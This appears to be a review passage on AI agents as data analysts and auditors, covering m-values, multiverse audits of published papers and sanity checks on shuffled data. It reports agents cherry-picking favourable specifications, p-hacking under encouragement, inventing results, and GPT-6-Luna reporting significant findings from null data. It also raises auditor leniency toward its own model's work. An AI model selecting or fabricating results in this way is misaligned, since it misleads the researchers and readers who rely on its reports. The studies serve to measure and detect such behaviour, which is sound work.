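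These results seem to contradict those of Bertran and colleagues, who found that an opinion about the hypothesis changed little. The difference may be due to how much the agents explored. Miao and colleagues required every agent to fit 100 specifications and reminded it of its opinion in each round, while Bertran and colleagues let each agent decide how much to explore. In Miao and colleagues' study, an opinion had almost no effect on the ten analyses in the first round, but a large effect once an agent had seen many results and had to choose among them. The two studies also used different models and different kinds of opinion, so only an experiment that varies the number of rounds could confirm this explanation. Neither study shows how often an agent with an opinion would fit 100 specifications unprompted.

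### What auditors and reviewers noticed

Because Bertran and colleagues knew which agents they had pushed, their study comes close to the missing test of how well an auditor can detect selection. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, with instructions to act as a critical journal reviewer. It read the full record of each run, including the code and the intermediate results, and rejected these shares of the analyses:

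| Analyst | Sceptical | Neutral | Favourable | Search for support | Encouragement to p-hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% | 5% | 3% | 41% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 29% | 21% | 39% | 32% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 19% | 17% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31% | 29% | 31% | 82% | 84% |
| All | 21% | 23% | 22% | 53% | 57% |

The auditor rejected more than half of the analyses from agents instructed to search, and about 22% of the others. Specification searches, exaggerated conclusions and departures from the agreed estimand were much more common among the rejected analyses. Removing these analyses narrowed the differences between the sets of instructions, but agents instructed to search still supported the hypothesis more often. For television news, the approved estimates still ranged from negative to positive.

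These rates would not justify accusing anyone. In the earlier example of 1,000 analysts, 200 of whom select their results, an auditor with these rates would flag about 110 selectors and 176 others, so only 38% of the people flagged would be selectors. This standard is harsh because the auditor's job was to find invalid analyses, and some agents that were not pushed did submit invalid ones, including reports with invented results. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes false findings that come from a lack of ability from those where something other than the evidence shapes the conclusion, but a single verdict on each analysis does not separate the two.

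The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show most clearly how the auditor could miss p-hacking. The auditor rejected 32% of Haiku's analyses when the instructions encouraged p-hacking and 29% when they were neutral. Yet the encouragement made Haiku, like the other models, more likely to report support for the hypotheses, so the auditor caught little of whatever caused the increase. The auditor was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models used as analysts, and it rejected Sonnet's analyses least often. Sonnet may have done better work, but the experiment can't rule out that the auditor was lenient towards analyses like its own.

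Miao and colleagues avoided this by having Codex with GPT-5.4 review Claude's work. The reviewer read a structured summary of each reported analysis, about as detailed as a published methods section, and judged whether it contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. Of the 160 analyses, 137 (86%) passed, with similar rates for the two sides of each question. Another agent had already checked the analyses and repaired some of the statistical methods, so the 86% is the pass rate after those repairs.

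People with doctoral-level training in statistics then reviewed 40 of the analyses, three people to each, without knowing that an AI agent had produced them. For 31 of the 40 (78%), a majority of the three reviewers passed the analysis. The average reviewer passed 69%. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 (70%). This is only slightly better than chance, since two reviewers who each passed three-quarters at random would agree on 62.5%. The human reviewers also often disagreed with one another. The pass rates show that analyses with opposite conclusions can pass review, but they are weaker evidence that all those analyses were sound.

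Neither the people nor the AI reviewer could have detected the selection, because the summaries didn't mention the other 99 specifications. The auditor in the study by Bertran and colleagues had the full record and still approved nearly half of the analyses from agents instructed to search. But it judged each analysis separately and did not compare the reported result with a set of alternatives.

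An AI agent can also run the alternative analyses, although somebody still has to interpret them. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, describes asking Claude Code to reproduce one of her papers and add a multiverse analysis. The paper was about how people label images when they can see how uncertain a model's predictions are. The agent varied the statistical model and the prior assumptions, and did the work far faster than she or a graduate student could have. At first it looked only at overall effects, although her hypotheses concerned particular conditions of the experiment. It then summarised the analysis by the share of specifications with significant results. Hullman objects that this share has no clear meaning, because specifications are not random draws from a population. The share depends on which variations the agent happened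 to include, and she had given it very little guidance about what to vary.

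## Placing a reported result among analyses generated by AI agents

Miao and colleagues propose a way to create the population of analyses that Hullman said was missing. AI agents produce thousands of analyses of one question, and an auditor checks where a reported result falls among them. The paper calls the resulting number the m-value, short for "multiverse value", and the procedure for estimating it Agentic Bootstrap.

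### What the m-value measures

Call the reported result *t*. Draw an analysis at random from some distribution of defensible analyses, run it on the same data, and call its result *T*. The two-sided m-value is

*m* = 2 × min{Pr(*T* ≤ *t*), Pr(*T* ≥ *t*)}

The m-value is twice the smaller of two shares, the share of analyses with a result at least as high as the reported one and the share with a result at least as low. If each of the 30 specifications in the sales table gets equal weight, the 30% figure, which is the highest result, has an m-value of 2 × 1/30, or about .067. The whole company's growth of 15.9% since 2020 is the third-highest result, so its m-value is 2 × 3/30, or .20. With equal weights, an m-value below .05 requires at least 41 specifications, so no result in this table can have one.

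The m-value also changes with the set of analyses. Among the ten results for the North, the 30% figure has an m-value of .20. Among the five figures for the whole company's own growth, it has an m-value of zero, because none of them reaches 30%.

An m-value measures how often other analyses of the same data give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. It can differ a lot from a p-value, which measures how often the same analysis would give such a result on other data if there were no effect. If the sales figures came from a sample of shops, the North's lead of 16.7 points over the rival would have a p-value of about .04, but its m-value is .13 because it is the second-highest result in the table.

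Miao and colleagues give a label to each combination of the two:

| | High m (typical of the analyses) | Low m (unusual among the analyses) |
|---|---|---|
| Low p | Robust signal | Analysis-fragile |
| High p | No effect | Inconsistent |

The "inconsistent" case covers a non-significant result that lies far from what most analyses give, as a null-hacked result might. In Bryan and colleagues' curve for the two days before the election, the two specifications with Gerber and colleagues' control variables gave the lowest of 218 estimates. Neither estimate was significant, and both would have m-values below .02.

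### How the agents supply the analyses

For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues reused the set-up of their persona experiment and added agents with no assigned opinion:

1. A language model reads the question and a description of the data, and writes three personas. One believes that immigration undermines support for social programmes, one doubts it, and the third is simply a scientist.
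2. Twenty agents per persona each fit and log 100 specifications.
3. An AI reviewer checks each specification and keeps it if a competent researcher could defend it as one reasonable way to answer the question.
4. The specifications that pass go into a single pool, where each has equal weight.
5. The auditor looks up where the reported result falls in the pool.

Miao and colleagues use agents with opposing personas because an analyst's beliefs influence which analyses they consider. They expect these agents to reach analyses that an agent without an opinion might never try. The neutral agents show what the model does by default.

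The 60 agents fitted about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 (about 73%) passed the review. This cost about $100 in total, and one pool can be reused for every claim about the same question and data.

Each agent builds on its own earlier work, so m-values are less precise than they would be if all 4,392 specifications in the pool were independent. With independent specifications, an m-value of .05 would have a standard error of about .005. In the worst case, where each of the 60 runs counted as a single draw, the standard error would be about .04. Miao and colleagues therefore calculate uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

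### The map of the immigration question

The 4,392 estimates, sorted by size, form a specification curve that no person had to design. Of these, 71% are negative, meaning that more immigration goes with less support for social programmes. The median is −0.0017, meaning that the probability of supporting a programme is 0.17 percentage points lower for each additional percentage point of immigrants in the population. The curves for the opposing personas overlap heavily, so the personas changed how often agents tried certain analyses more than which analyses they could find.

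Some choices shifted the sign strongly, even after adjustment for the others:

| Choice | Odds ratio for a positive estimate (95% interval) | Chance of a positive estimate, if it would otherwise be 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants' share of the population | 0.11 (0.08 to 0.16) | 10% |
| Yearly flow of migrants | 5.3 (2.8 to 10.1) | 84% |
| All countries pooled | 1.4 (1.2 to 1.7) | 58% |
| Adjustment for stable differences between countries | 0.75 (0.63 to 0.90) | 43% |

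No single choice determined the sign, but combinations of choices nearly did. Miao and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict the sign from a description of each specification. Given a random pair of specifications, one positive and one negative, the model would correctly identify which was which 92% of the time. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because the test data could include near-copies of training specifications from the same agent run.

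The most useful predictors included the social programme and the countries an analysis covered, so the pool mixes estimands. Immigration could reduce support for unemployment benefits and leave support for health care unchanged. An analyst who reported only the first result would then look unusual even though it contradicted no one else's. Someone auditing a claim about unemployment benefits should compare it with other analyses of unemployment benefits.

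Miao and colleagues compare results using the z-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. A result is significant when z is below −1.96 or above 1.96. The middle 95% of the pool runs from −5.3 to 2.9, so results outside this range have an m-value below .05. For the estimates themselves, the corresponding range is 0.040 wide, nearly three times the average width of a single analysis's 95% confidence interval (0.014).

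With these numbers, the label "robust signal" can be misleading. Suppose a team reports a significant positive effect with z = 2.5 (p = .012). This result lies inside the range, so its m-value is above .05 and it would count as robust in the table, although 71% of the specifications have the opposite sign. A result of z = −4 would also count as robust, but it would support the opposite conclusion. The m-value measures whether a result is typical, and contradictory results can both be typical when analyses disagree widely. To judge robustness, a reader also needs the spread of the pool and the share of analyses on each side of zero.

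### The human reports

Miao and colleagues then placed human results in the pool. They took these from the experiment that Borjas and Breznau had analysed and kept only the 42 teams that started with a strong belief for or against the hypothesis, which left 897 specifications.

| | Expected or comparison share | Human reports |
|---|---|---|
| All reports, m below .05 | 5% expected | 13.5% |
| All reports, m below .01 | 1% expected | 1.8% |
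| Significant reports only, m below .05 | 16.7% of the agents' significant specifications | 40% |

They describe the excess as consistent with substantial selective reporting. They also stress that it is concentrated among significant reports, but this adds little to the first row because any z-statistic outside the range from −5.3 to 2.9 is significant, so every report with an m-value below .05 must be significant. The shares imply that similar proportions of the human reports and the agents' specifications were significant, about 34% (13.5/40) and about 30% (5/16.7), but the significant human results were more extreme.

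Miao and colleagues also report that, for both groups of teams, the human m-values differ from the expected pattern with p-values around 10⁻¹⁰ or smaller. Those calculations treat 897 reports as independent, but each team contributed about 21 on average, and a team's models tend to be similar. The true p-values must be much larger, though an excess this big could well survive a correction for that dependence.

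Auspurg and Brüderl's objections to the gap between the two camps don't affect this test, because the m-values don't involve a regression on the teams' characteristics.

### Other reasons for unusual results

If analysts drew their analyses at random from the agents' pool, 5% of their reports would have m-values below .05. Miao and colleagues prove this, but the proof requires that analysts and agents draw from the same distribution. Human analysts could draw from a different distribution even if they never look at their results.

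Suppose agents measure immigration by yearly flows in 20% of their specifications, and 10% of these flow specifications fall in the top 2.5% of the pool, compared with about 0.6% of the others. If human analysts prefer flows and use them half the time, about 5.3% of their reports will fall in that top tail. This is about twice the expected 2.5%, even though no analyst chose a specification for its result.

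The agents' instructions make such a difference likely. Each agent had to vary seven kinds of choice systematically, try subgroups and single years, and range from no control variables to a full set. Someone looking for the best analysis would not work this way. Balaji and colleagues point out that the instructions also fixed those seven kinds of choice in advance. They note that when Bertran and colleagues tried to sort 1,120 decisions recovered from their AI analysts' work into a fixed list, about a third did not fit.

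About 80% of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that the agents had also used. The overlap in complete analyses must be smaller, since two analyses can use the same type of model and differ in everything else.

Standard errors that are too small could also have produced some of the excess. An estimate of −0.010 with a standard error of 0.004 has z = −2.5, well inside the range. With a standard error of 0.0015, the same estimate has z = −6.7 and an m-value below .05. Immigration levels in these data vary across only about 107 combinations of country and year, so a model that treats some 150,000 respondents as independent will make the standard error far too small. According to Miao and colleagues, the agents' specifications were critiqued, revised and reviewed. The human reports needed only a usable z-statistic, so some may be in the tails because of a statistical mistake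 that the agents' process would have corrected.

That process was not perfect either. One human report had z = −12.2 and an m-value of .03, so about 1.5% of the agents' specifications (some 66) were at least as extreme in the same direction. At least some of these probably also have standard errors that are too small.

An unusual analysis may also be better than the common ones. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulated study of inflammation, the correct analyses were a small minority, and an m-value calculated from the full set would have counted against them. The available evidence on the immigration teams suggests the opposite. Borjas and Breznau found in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* that peers gave lower ratings to the methods of teams with strong views in either direction, and that these lower-rated models helped produce the differences in results. Peers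 may mark down methods because they are unfamiliar, but if the ratings are fair, the unusual results came partly from weaker methods. That would be a good reason to distrust them, even if no one chose an analysis for its result.

The personas introduce an error in the other direction. Two-thirds of the agents behind the pool had been assigned an opinion, and such agents had drifted towards results that suited it. Their searching probably widened the tails of the pool's distribution, which makes a selected human result look less extreme. A pool built from neutral agents might have flagged more than 13.5%.

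As a group, the human teams clearly reported more extreme z-statistics than the agents' pool contains, but this comparison can't establish how much of the excess came from selection. Selection is also a less obvious explanation here than for published papers, because these teams had little to gain from a striking result. A more direct test of selection would be to check whether reports with low m-values departed from the teams' advance plans more often than other reports did.

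### How stable the m-value is

Miao and colleagues call Agentic Bootstrap a diagnostic tool and accept that its results depend on the agent software, the personas and the prompts. Repeated runs may give different numbers, and companies keep updating their models, which makes exact replication harder. Miao and colleagues want researchers to report the full protocol and the sampling uncertainty with any m-value.

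As a check, they rebuilt the pool with OpenAI's Codex and GPT-5.4 instead of Anthropic's Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6. The two sets of m-values for the human reports had a rank correlation of .93. This is limited evidence that the pools are alike, because both sets come from the same human z-statistics. Any two pools with similar medians will rank those in much the same order, even if one pool is far wider than the other.

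Agreement on individual reports is more informative. The two pools agreed on whether the m-value was below .05 for 93% of the reports, compared with about 77% if each had flagged 13.5% at random. But they disagreed on about 63 of the 897 reports, and each pool would have flagged only about 121. If both flagged the same number, about a quarter of the reports flagged by one pool would have passed with the other. This much agreement may be enough for describing a whole literature, but it is a weak basis for judging one paper.

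Newer models raise a bigger difficulty. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, repeated the persona experiment on the immigration question with three models:

| Model | Anti-immigration agents with a significant negative result | Pro-immigration agents with a significant positive result | Difference in average z (anti minus pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 18 | 9 of 19 | −4.5 |
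| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | None | None | +0.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna | None | None | +0.2 |

The effect of the personas replicated almost unchanged with the original model but disappeared with the two newer ones. Opposing personas are meant to push agents toward different parts of the range of analyses. If they no longer do, a pool built with a current model may be narrower, and the same human report could get a different m-value because a newer model generated the pool.

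Gunsilius and colleagues also found errors in the data file that Miao and colleagues distributed. The file assigned some respondents to the wrong country and had the wrong survey questions in some outcome columns. Gunsilius and colleagues rebuilt the file and got similar results for Sonnet 4.6 on both versions, so they suspect that the errors arose when Miao and colleagues prepared the file for release and did not affect the original analysis. They add that a figure in the original supplement implies a gap of 4.2 between the two sides' average z-statistics, whereas the main text gives 5.7.

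### A selected result with an ordinary m-value

Gunsilius and colleagues' main criticism is that the m-value depends on which personas are in the pool. Adding an extremely anti-immigration persona would shift the pool towards negative estimates, which could make a previously unusual negative result typical without any change in the result or the data. They also note that a low m-value does not measure the strength of the evidence against the hypothesis of no effect.

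Their own experiment shows most clearly that an unusual result is not the same as a selected one. They gave GPT-6-Luna the corrected immigration data and a request from an imaginary researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, who wanted to open a policy brief with "the most compelling finding". The agent ran the same regression for each of six social programmes. All six estimates were negative, and the agent chose support for the unemployed because its estimate was the most clearly negative. The result had z = −2.63 and p = .0123.

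The log clearly shows that the agent chose this analysis based on its result. To place the result among other analyses, Gunsilius and colleagues ran 60 agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and nonpartisan requests. The agents estimated 811 analyses in total. About 12% had a z-statistic of −2.63 or lower, so the m-value was .23. An auditor using a threshold of .05 would not have flagged the result.

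They measured the selection by rerunning the agent on subsets of the data. They drew random subsets of 16 of the 46 countries and ran the agent's chosen regression on each. They then formed two groups of 500 subsets, one in which that regression gave a p-value of .0123 or less and one in which the p-value was higher. A fresh copy of the agent, given the original request, analysed each subset. It chose the same analysis in 79 of the 500 low-p-value subsets (15.8%) and in 32 of the 500 others (6.4%).

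An agent that ignored the results would have chosen it about equally often in both groups. To correct the p-value, Gunsilius and colleagues divide the first rate, 15.8%, by the agent's overall rate of choosing that analysis, then multiply the original p-value by the result. If there were no effect, favourable data would turn up only 1.23% of the time, so the overall rate is .0123 × 15.8% + .9877 × 6.4%, or about 6.5%. The multiplier is therefore 2.42, and the corrected p-value is .030. The finding is weaker than the agent reported but still significant.

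The newer models resist personas, but they can still cherry-pick results. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna for a compelling finding from simulated trials in which the treatment had no effect, it reported a significant result in 97 of 99.

To use the replay method, an auditor needs the agent, its exact instructions and the ability to restart it with no memory of the first attempt. The method also assumes that the agent describes its own analysis accurately and that nobody revised the request after seeing results. Some AI-generated analyses can meet these conditions, but papers written by people cannot. For those papers, the m-value can still show that a result is unusual, but the auditor needs other evidence to find out why.

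## Agents that audit published papers

Gao and Xiao concluded from their 150-agent pilot that running many agents on one data set is a wasteful way to discover analytic choices. Most of the agents came up with the same few choices, and they copied one another when they could. To audit published papers, Gao and Xiao instead have one agent list the choices, another judge them, and a script run each combination once. They start from each paper's original data and code, so they can also check its claims about robustness, which isn't possible with an m-value.

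### How an audit works

The method, which Gao and Xiao call agentic multiverse analysis, requires a replication package, meaning the data and code that authors share alongside a paper. Eight agents each do one job:

1. *Set the target.* An agent writes down the paper's main claim and the estimate behind it, usually from the first column of the main results table. A person reviews this before the audit begins.
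2. *Reproduce the estimate.* The audit stops if the agent can't get within 15% of the published figure.
3. *List the choices.* An agent reads the data and code and lists every plausible option, including ones it suspects are wrong.
4. *Judge the options and fix the significance test.* A different agent rates each option valid, questionable or invalid, using Simonsohn and colleagues' three conditions for a reasonable specification. It holds the authors' own choices to the same standard. It then picks four to eight choices to vary, which usually gives 100 to 250 specifications, and names the test that will decide whether each result is significant. At this stage no agent has estimated an alternative specification.
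5. *Run the specifications.* An agent writes and runs a script that estimates all of them.
6. *Review the code.* Another agent checks the script and recalculates three random estimates. Serious errors send the script back for repair.
7. *Compare the results with the paper.* An agent looks up what the authors say about the three to six choices that most threaten their claim, and reruns any check they describe.
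8. *Write the report.* A script has to calculate every number in it.

The code reviews found five errors that made results untrustworthy and 41 less serious but still important ones. One agent labelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test. Another built a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, but let the real effect influence the result. Both mistakes would have produced plausible numbers.

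An audit cost between $28 and $96, with a median of $56, and took two to five hours of agent time.

Three measures summarise the results:

- *Sign consistency* is the share of valid specifications that have the published sign.
- The *survival rate* is the share that have the published sign and are also significant (p < .05) by the chosen test.
- The *invalidation rate* belongs to a single analytic choice. It is the gap between the highest and lowest survival rates among that choice's options.

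The hurricane curve, for example, has a sign consistency of 98.6% and a survival rate of 2.1%.

### Ten papers from one journal

Gao and Xiao tried the method on ten papers from a leading management journal, which they called Papers A to J to protect the authors. They drew five at random and selected the other five, including three they chose while still building the pipeline. The results therefore don't describe the journal as a whole. The agents reproduced all ten main results almost exactly, then proposed 1,857 options and rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The final sets contained 1,755 specifications.

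| Paper | Specifications | Sign consistency | Survival rate | Survival rate, second model | Main source of fragility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | 0% | Definition of the outcome |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | 30% | Clustering of standard errors |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | 6% | Clustering of standard errors |
| D | 192 | 99%; 40% | 78%; 7% | 0% | Which of two outcomes |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | 0% | Comparison group |
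| F | 170 | 100%; 68% | 67%; 20% | 0% | Main or secondary analysis |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | 6% | Data cleaning and significance test |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | 38% | Significance test |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | 46% | Control for earlier trends |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | 0% | Comparison between or within units |

*D has two outcomes and F has two analyses, so each has two figures. The second model's figure is comparable with the first figure for D and the second for F.*

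Most specifications keep the published sign, but far fewer are significant. In Paper C, this is because the estimates are imprecise, not because they contradict one another. The median estimate is about 1.2 times the published one. However, the treatment varied between areas, and Paper C calculated its standard errors at a finer level, which overstates the amount of independent information in the data. Clustering by area accounts for this and raises the p-value of the paper's own specification from below .001 to .15.

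#### Four of the papers in detail

Paper A compares outcomes shortly before and after a policy change. All 216 estimates are positive, but the median is about half the published effect. The validating agent had ruled out the paper's control variables because several were measured after the change, and the policy might have affected them. Two of them did jump at the date of the change (p = .046 and .048). Those p-values are weak evidence on their own, but leaving out controls that the policy might have affected is sensible regardless.

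Significance in Paper A depends on how the outcome is defined. With the published definition, 58% of the distinct estimates are significant, compared with 2% under the alternative, so this choice has an invalidation rate of 56 points. Gao and Xiao also tested the curve as a whole by reassigning the policy's start to each of 172 other dates, which gave p = .035 for the median estimate. The first version of this test had given p = .09. The code reviewer then moved the false dates further from the real one because most of the nearby comparisons included the real change. The reason was good, but the revision was made after the script had run, and it made a non-significant result significant. Audits also involve analytic choices that can change their results, and Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the joint result is open to dispute.

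Paper E studies a treatment that different groups adopted at different times. The usual regression for such data sometimes compares groups just getting the treatment with groups that already have it. Suppose a policy raises sales by 2 in its first year and by 6 in its second, relative to having no policy. Region 1 adopts it in 2020 and Region 2 in 2021. Between those years, sales rise by 4 in Region 1 and by 2 in Region 2. An analyst who uses Region 1 as the baseline would conclude that the policy lowered Region 2's sales by 2, although it raised sales in both regions.

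The published estimate in Paper E comes entirely from comparisons with groups that already had the treatment. Without those comparisons, 84 of the 108 estimates (78%) have the opposite sign. Only one of those 84 is significant, so they don't show that the treatment has the opposite effect. None of the other 24 is significant, so the 108 estimates don't support the published claim either.

In Paper H, treatment was randomly assigned, so the agents could repeatedly redraw the assignment and rerun the paper's regression to see what it estimates when there is no effect. The average estimate should have been zero but was about four-fifths of the published estimate, because the regression did not fully adjust for an existing difference between subgroups. Fully adjusting for it brought the average to zero and reduced the published estimate by about 40%.

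Paper H's survival rate depends on which significance test is right. Under a randomisation test, which compares the real estimate with estimates from the redrawn assignments, none of the 180 specifications is significant, and the paper's own has p = .229. Paper H used a wild cluster bootstrap, which simulates new data by randomly flipping the signs of whole clusters' residuals, and its specification is significant under that test. The randomisation test has one clear advantage for the paper's own regression. It allows for the bias in the real assignment, because the redrawn assignments contain the same bias. Even so, two other AI models preferred the bootstrap, and one of them calculated a survival rate of 38%.

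Paper J looks less robust after a placebo test. Of its 192 specifications, 91 survive, but 90 of those 91 fail the test because they also show an "effect" before the treatment took place. The specifications divide evenly between two designs. Of the 96 that compare treated units with others, 90 survive. Of the 96 that compare each unit with itself over time, only one does. The first design probably picks up differences that already existed, and varying the specifications within that design doesn't correct the error.

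#### What the papers said about their own robustness

Five of the ten papers make an explicit robustness claim that turned out to be wrong on their own data. One says that clustering standard errors at the level of treatment does not change the results, but every main specification loses significance with that clustering. Paper E says that its results are similar without some of the treated groups, but the estimate falls to about zero. Paper A's claim about the outcome definition fails under the alternative definition. Another paper calls a diagnostic result harmless, but its own code's output contradicts this. The fifth prints a diagnostic table that doesn't match the sample its main procedure produces.

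This is stronger evidence than a low survival rate because it doesn't depend on an agent's judgment about which specifications are reasonable. Anyone with the data can run the check the authors named. But the result doesn't show why the statements are wrong. Gao and Xiao also found that choices the authors had explained and defended, such as Paper F's functional form, often held up.

### How much depends on the auditor

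The original audits used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Gao and Xiao then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeat all ten without seeing the first results. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same overall verdict as the original audit on six papers (B, C, E, F, G and J). The two sets of audits agreed on 221 of 334 matched options (66%). They agreed more often about estimation methods (74%) than about what to measure and in whom (60%). These figures leave out options that only one side proposed, so they overstate how similar the full lists were.

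On Papers A, D and H, the models differed on which significance test to use. For Paper D's first outcome, Claude used a test based on false treatment dates and got a survival rate of 78%. GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that there were too few treated and untreated units for an informative p-value, and its survival rate was zero. On Paper I, GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed controlling for a difference in trends that predated the treatment, and its survival rate was 46%. The original audit included that control in every specification and got a survival rate of 10%.

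Survival rates vary more between the two models than verdicts do. Both models classified Paper J's effect as indistinguishable from zero, but their survival rates were 47% and 0%. Across the ten papers, the two models' rates differ by an average of 28 percentage points, so the survival rate from one audit is not a reliable score for a paper.

Naming the test in advance stops an agent from picking one to suit its verdict. But choosing the test is itself an analytic choice with several defensible options, and the audit uses only one. Reporting the survival rate for each defensible test would have revealed the problem in Papers A, D and H in a single audit. A third model, GPT-6 Astra, judged the options again for four papers. It agreed with the other two models on Paper B, where textbooks give a clear answer, but endorsed none of the proposed tests for Papers A and D.

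### The same approach on 324 finance papers

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, applied a similar procedure to 324 papers that reuse 13 natural experiments, such as a pilot programme that lifted restrictions on short selling for some American stocks. The agents found the authors' data or code for only 20 papers. For most of the rest, they had to rebuild the data from commercial and public databases. (Agents in *Read the Paper, Write the Code (2026)* likewise work without the authors' code, but they do have the data.)

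Of the 324 papers, 306 claimed an effect in a particular direction. On average, 25% of a claim's specifications had the published sign and p < .10, a more lenient threshold than the ten-paper study used. The median was 15%, and for 23% of the claims no specification met both criteria. Overall, 32% of the estimates had the opposite sign.

The audit doesn't show that three-quarters of this literature is fragile, because the agents reproduced only 42% of the main estimates. They succeeded with 15 of the 18 papers for which they had the authors' materials, but with only 39% of the others, so differences in the data probably explain many of the failures. On average, 41% of specifications supported a claim that the agents had reproduced, compared with 14% for the rest. This difference is hard to interpret, because robust results may be easier to reproduce.

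The validating agent also excluded at least one of the authors' own options in 259 papers, which could have biased the results against those papers. But restoring those options raised the average share of supporting specifications only from 23% to 26%.

Among reproduced claims, specifications closer to the paper's own supported the claim more often. The paper's own specification supported it in 81% of cases, falling short of 100% mainly because the audit used a different significance test. The share fell to 64% when one choice changed, 57% when two changed and 47% when three or more did. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, because a specification chosen for its result should support the claim more often than similar specifications. Careful authors would also produce it if their choices were better than the alternatives. Because support falls as more choices change, an ordinary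 robustness table, which changes one choice at a time, tends to look more reassuring than a full multiverse analysis.

A single choice decided the result for 50 of the 306 claims (16%). In these cases, at least half the specifications supported the claim under one option and at most 10% did under another. This almost never happened when Gao and Xiao shuffled the option labels, so the pattern isn't just noise. They also had an agent find the riskiest choices in each paper, 1,855 in all. The papers' authors did not mention 42% of these choices and defended only 7%. For another 18%, they made a claim that the agents could not confirm. But that check usually relied on rebuilt data, so it is weaker evidence than the five false statements in the ten-paper study.

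### Intent and false alarms

Some details in the ten-paper study look like signs of selection. In one paper, the published sample is the only one of several versions that gives a significant result. In another, a non-significant test from an earlier public draft is missing from the final version.

Gao and Xiao decline to infer intent from either an unusual estimate or a missing test. Authors may have good reasons for a choice that they never wrote down, referees may ask for changes, and journals limit space. A missing test is closer to direct evidence than an unusual estimate, because it shows that somebody saw the result before it disappeared from the paper. But the authors might have dropped it because a referee thought it was a bad test.

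They also say ten papers are too few to estimate how often the method raises false alarms. They would like a benchmark that includes findings known to be robust, null results and papers with planted weaknesses.

The closest thing to a measured false-alarm rate comes from medicine. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, agents audited 20 papers based on an American cancer registry. They fully reproduced 579 findings and flagged 55 of them (9.5%) because another analysis might seriously change the conclusion. Experts reviewed ten of the flags. In nine cases, the agents had not shown that a defensible alternative would make an important difference, and the tenth needed more investigation. If these ten were typical, at least 90% of the flags were false alarms, though ten is a small sample.

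That rate may not apply to Gao and Xiao's method, because the medical agents mostly changed one choice at a time and did not use the same rules for validity. The rate also measures false alarms about robustness, not selection.

### Choices that appear only in the code

An agent that lists plausible alternatives can overlook choices that the authors made without mentioning them. ForkSCOPE, by Balaji and colleagues, instead starts with the code from many completed analyses and recovers the choices from what each script does.

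A language model labels every line of each script as part of a decision or as something else, such as loading a file or drawing a chart. It then links the decisions to statements in the written report. A decision with no matching statement is "silent". Next, the model treats two actions as the same option if swapping them would not change the analysis. It treats two options as alternatives unless one competent analyst could use both in the same script, in which case they belong to different analytic choices.

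Balaji and colleagues tried this on the red-card question, using 204 analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Bertran and colleagues' experiment and 19 by human teams that had shared their code. They found 3,946 individual decisions, which they reduced to 777 options for 317 analytic choices. Most of these choices came up in only a few analyses. Seventeen were "pivotal", meaning they came up in at least a quarter of the analyses, with a substantial split between options.

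About 7% to 9% of the decisions were silent, or between one and two per analysis. When the model had only the written reports, it recovered about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% in the human ones. The reports presumably mention many of the decisions it missed, but too vaguely to identify. An auditor who relies on the methods section would therefore miss many decisions, and somewhat more in human analyses than in AI ones.

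The share of analytic decisions left unstated in papers is uncertain, because it roughly doubled when a different Claude model read them, and nobody has established which model was right. An unstated decision also isn't evidence of selection, because analysts leave out many details that seem routine.

Bertran and colleagues had drawn up their own list of decisions for these analyses, and ForkSCOPE recovered at least 91% of it. But 60% of the decisions that ForkSCOPE found most often were not on the list. These included switching off all software warnings and searching for specifications outside the submitted code. The second is relevant to selective reporting because a script that contains only the final model can make it look as if the analyst never tried another.

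Of the AI analysts' choices, how they estimated standard errors best explained their verdicts, which fits the disagreements over significance tests in Gao and Xiao's audits. However, the analysts chose their own combinations of options, so this correlation may partly reflect other choices.

When Balaji and colleagues repeated the process from scratch, all 40 choices that had appeared in more than ten analyses appeared again. The total number of choices was less stable, varying between about 281 and 317 even when the model grouped identical options. The full exercise cost $804. Their software for browsing the results shows which choices matter but hides which option would raise or lower a result, so that people can't use it to find a favourable specification.

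### Testing an agent on data with nothing to find

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) audit the AI analyst instead of a paper. They give it a yes-or-no question and a data set, and ask for an answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They do this 100 times with the real data and 100 times after shuffling every column separately, which destroys any relationship between the variables. In both cases they also make changes that should not matter, such as adding irrelevant columns, renaming variables or telling the analyst which answer to expect.

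A "yes" counts only if the average answer on the real data is significantly above 50 and the overlap between the answers on real and shuffled data is below .2. The overlap is 0 when the two distributions are completely separate and 1 when they are identical.

They tested GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 data sets. Five passed both checks, including the red-card data, and five failed both, including the hurricane data. The agent's average answer on the five that failed was "no", so these failures aren't mistakes by the agent. For the hurricane data, that answer agrees with the specification curve. On the remaining data set, about student-teacher ratios in schools, the average answer was a weak yes (55.8), but the overlap was .28, which means the agent's answers were too similar to the ones it gave when there was nothing to find.

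A single run could give a "yes" on any of the 11 data sets, but the average over 100 runs would expose this for six of them.

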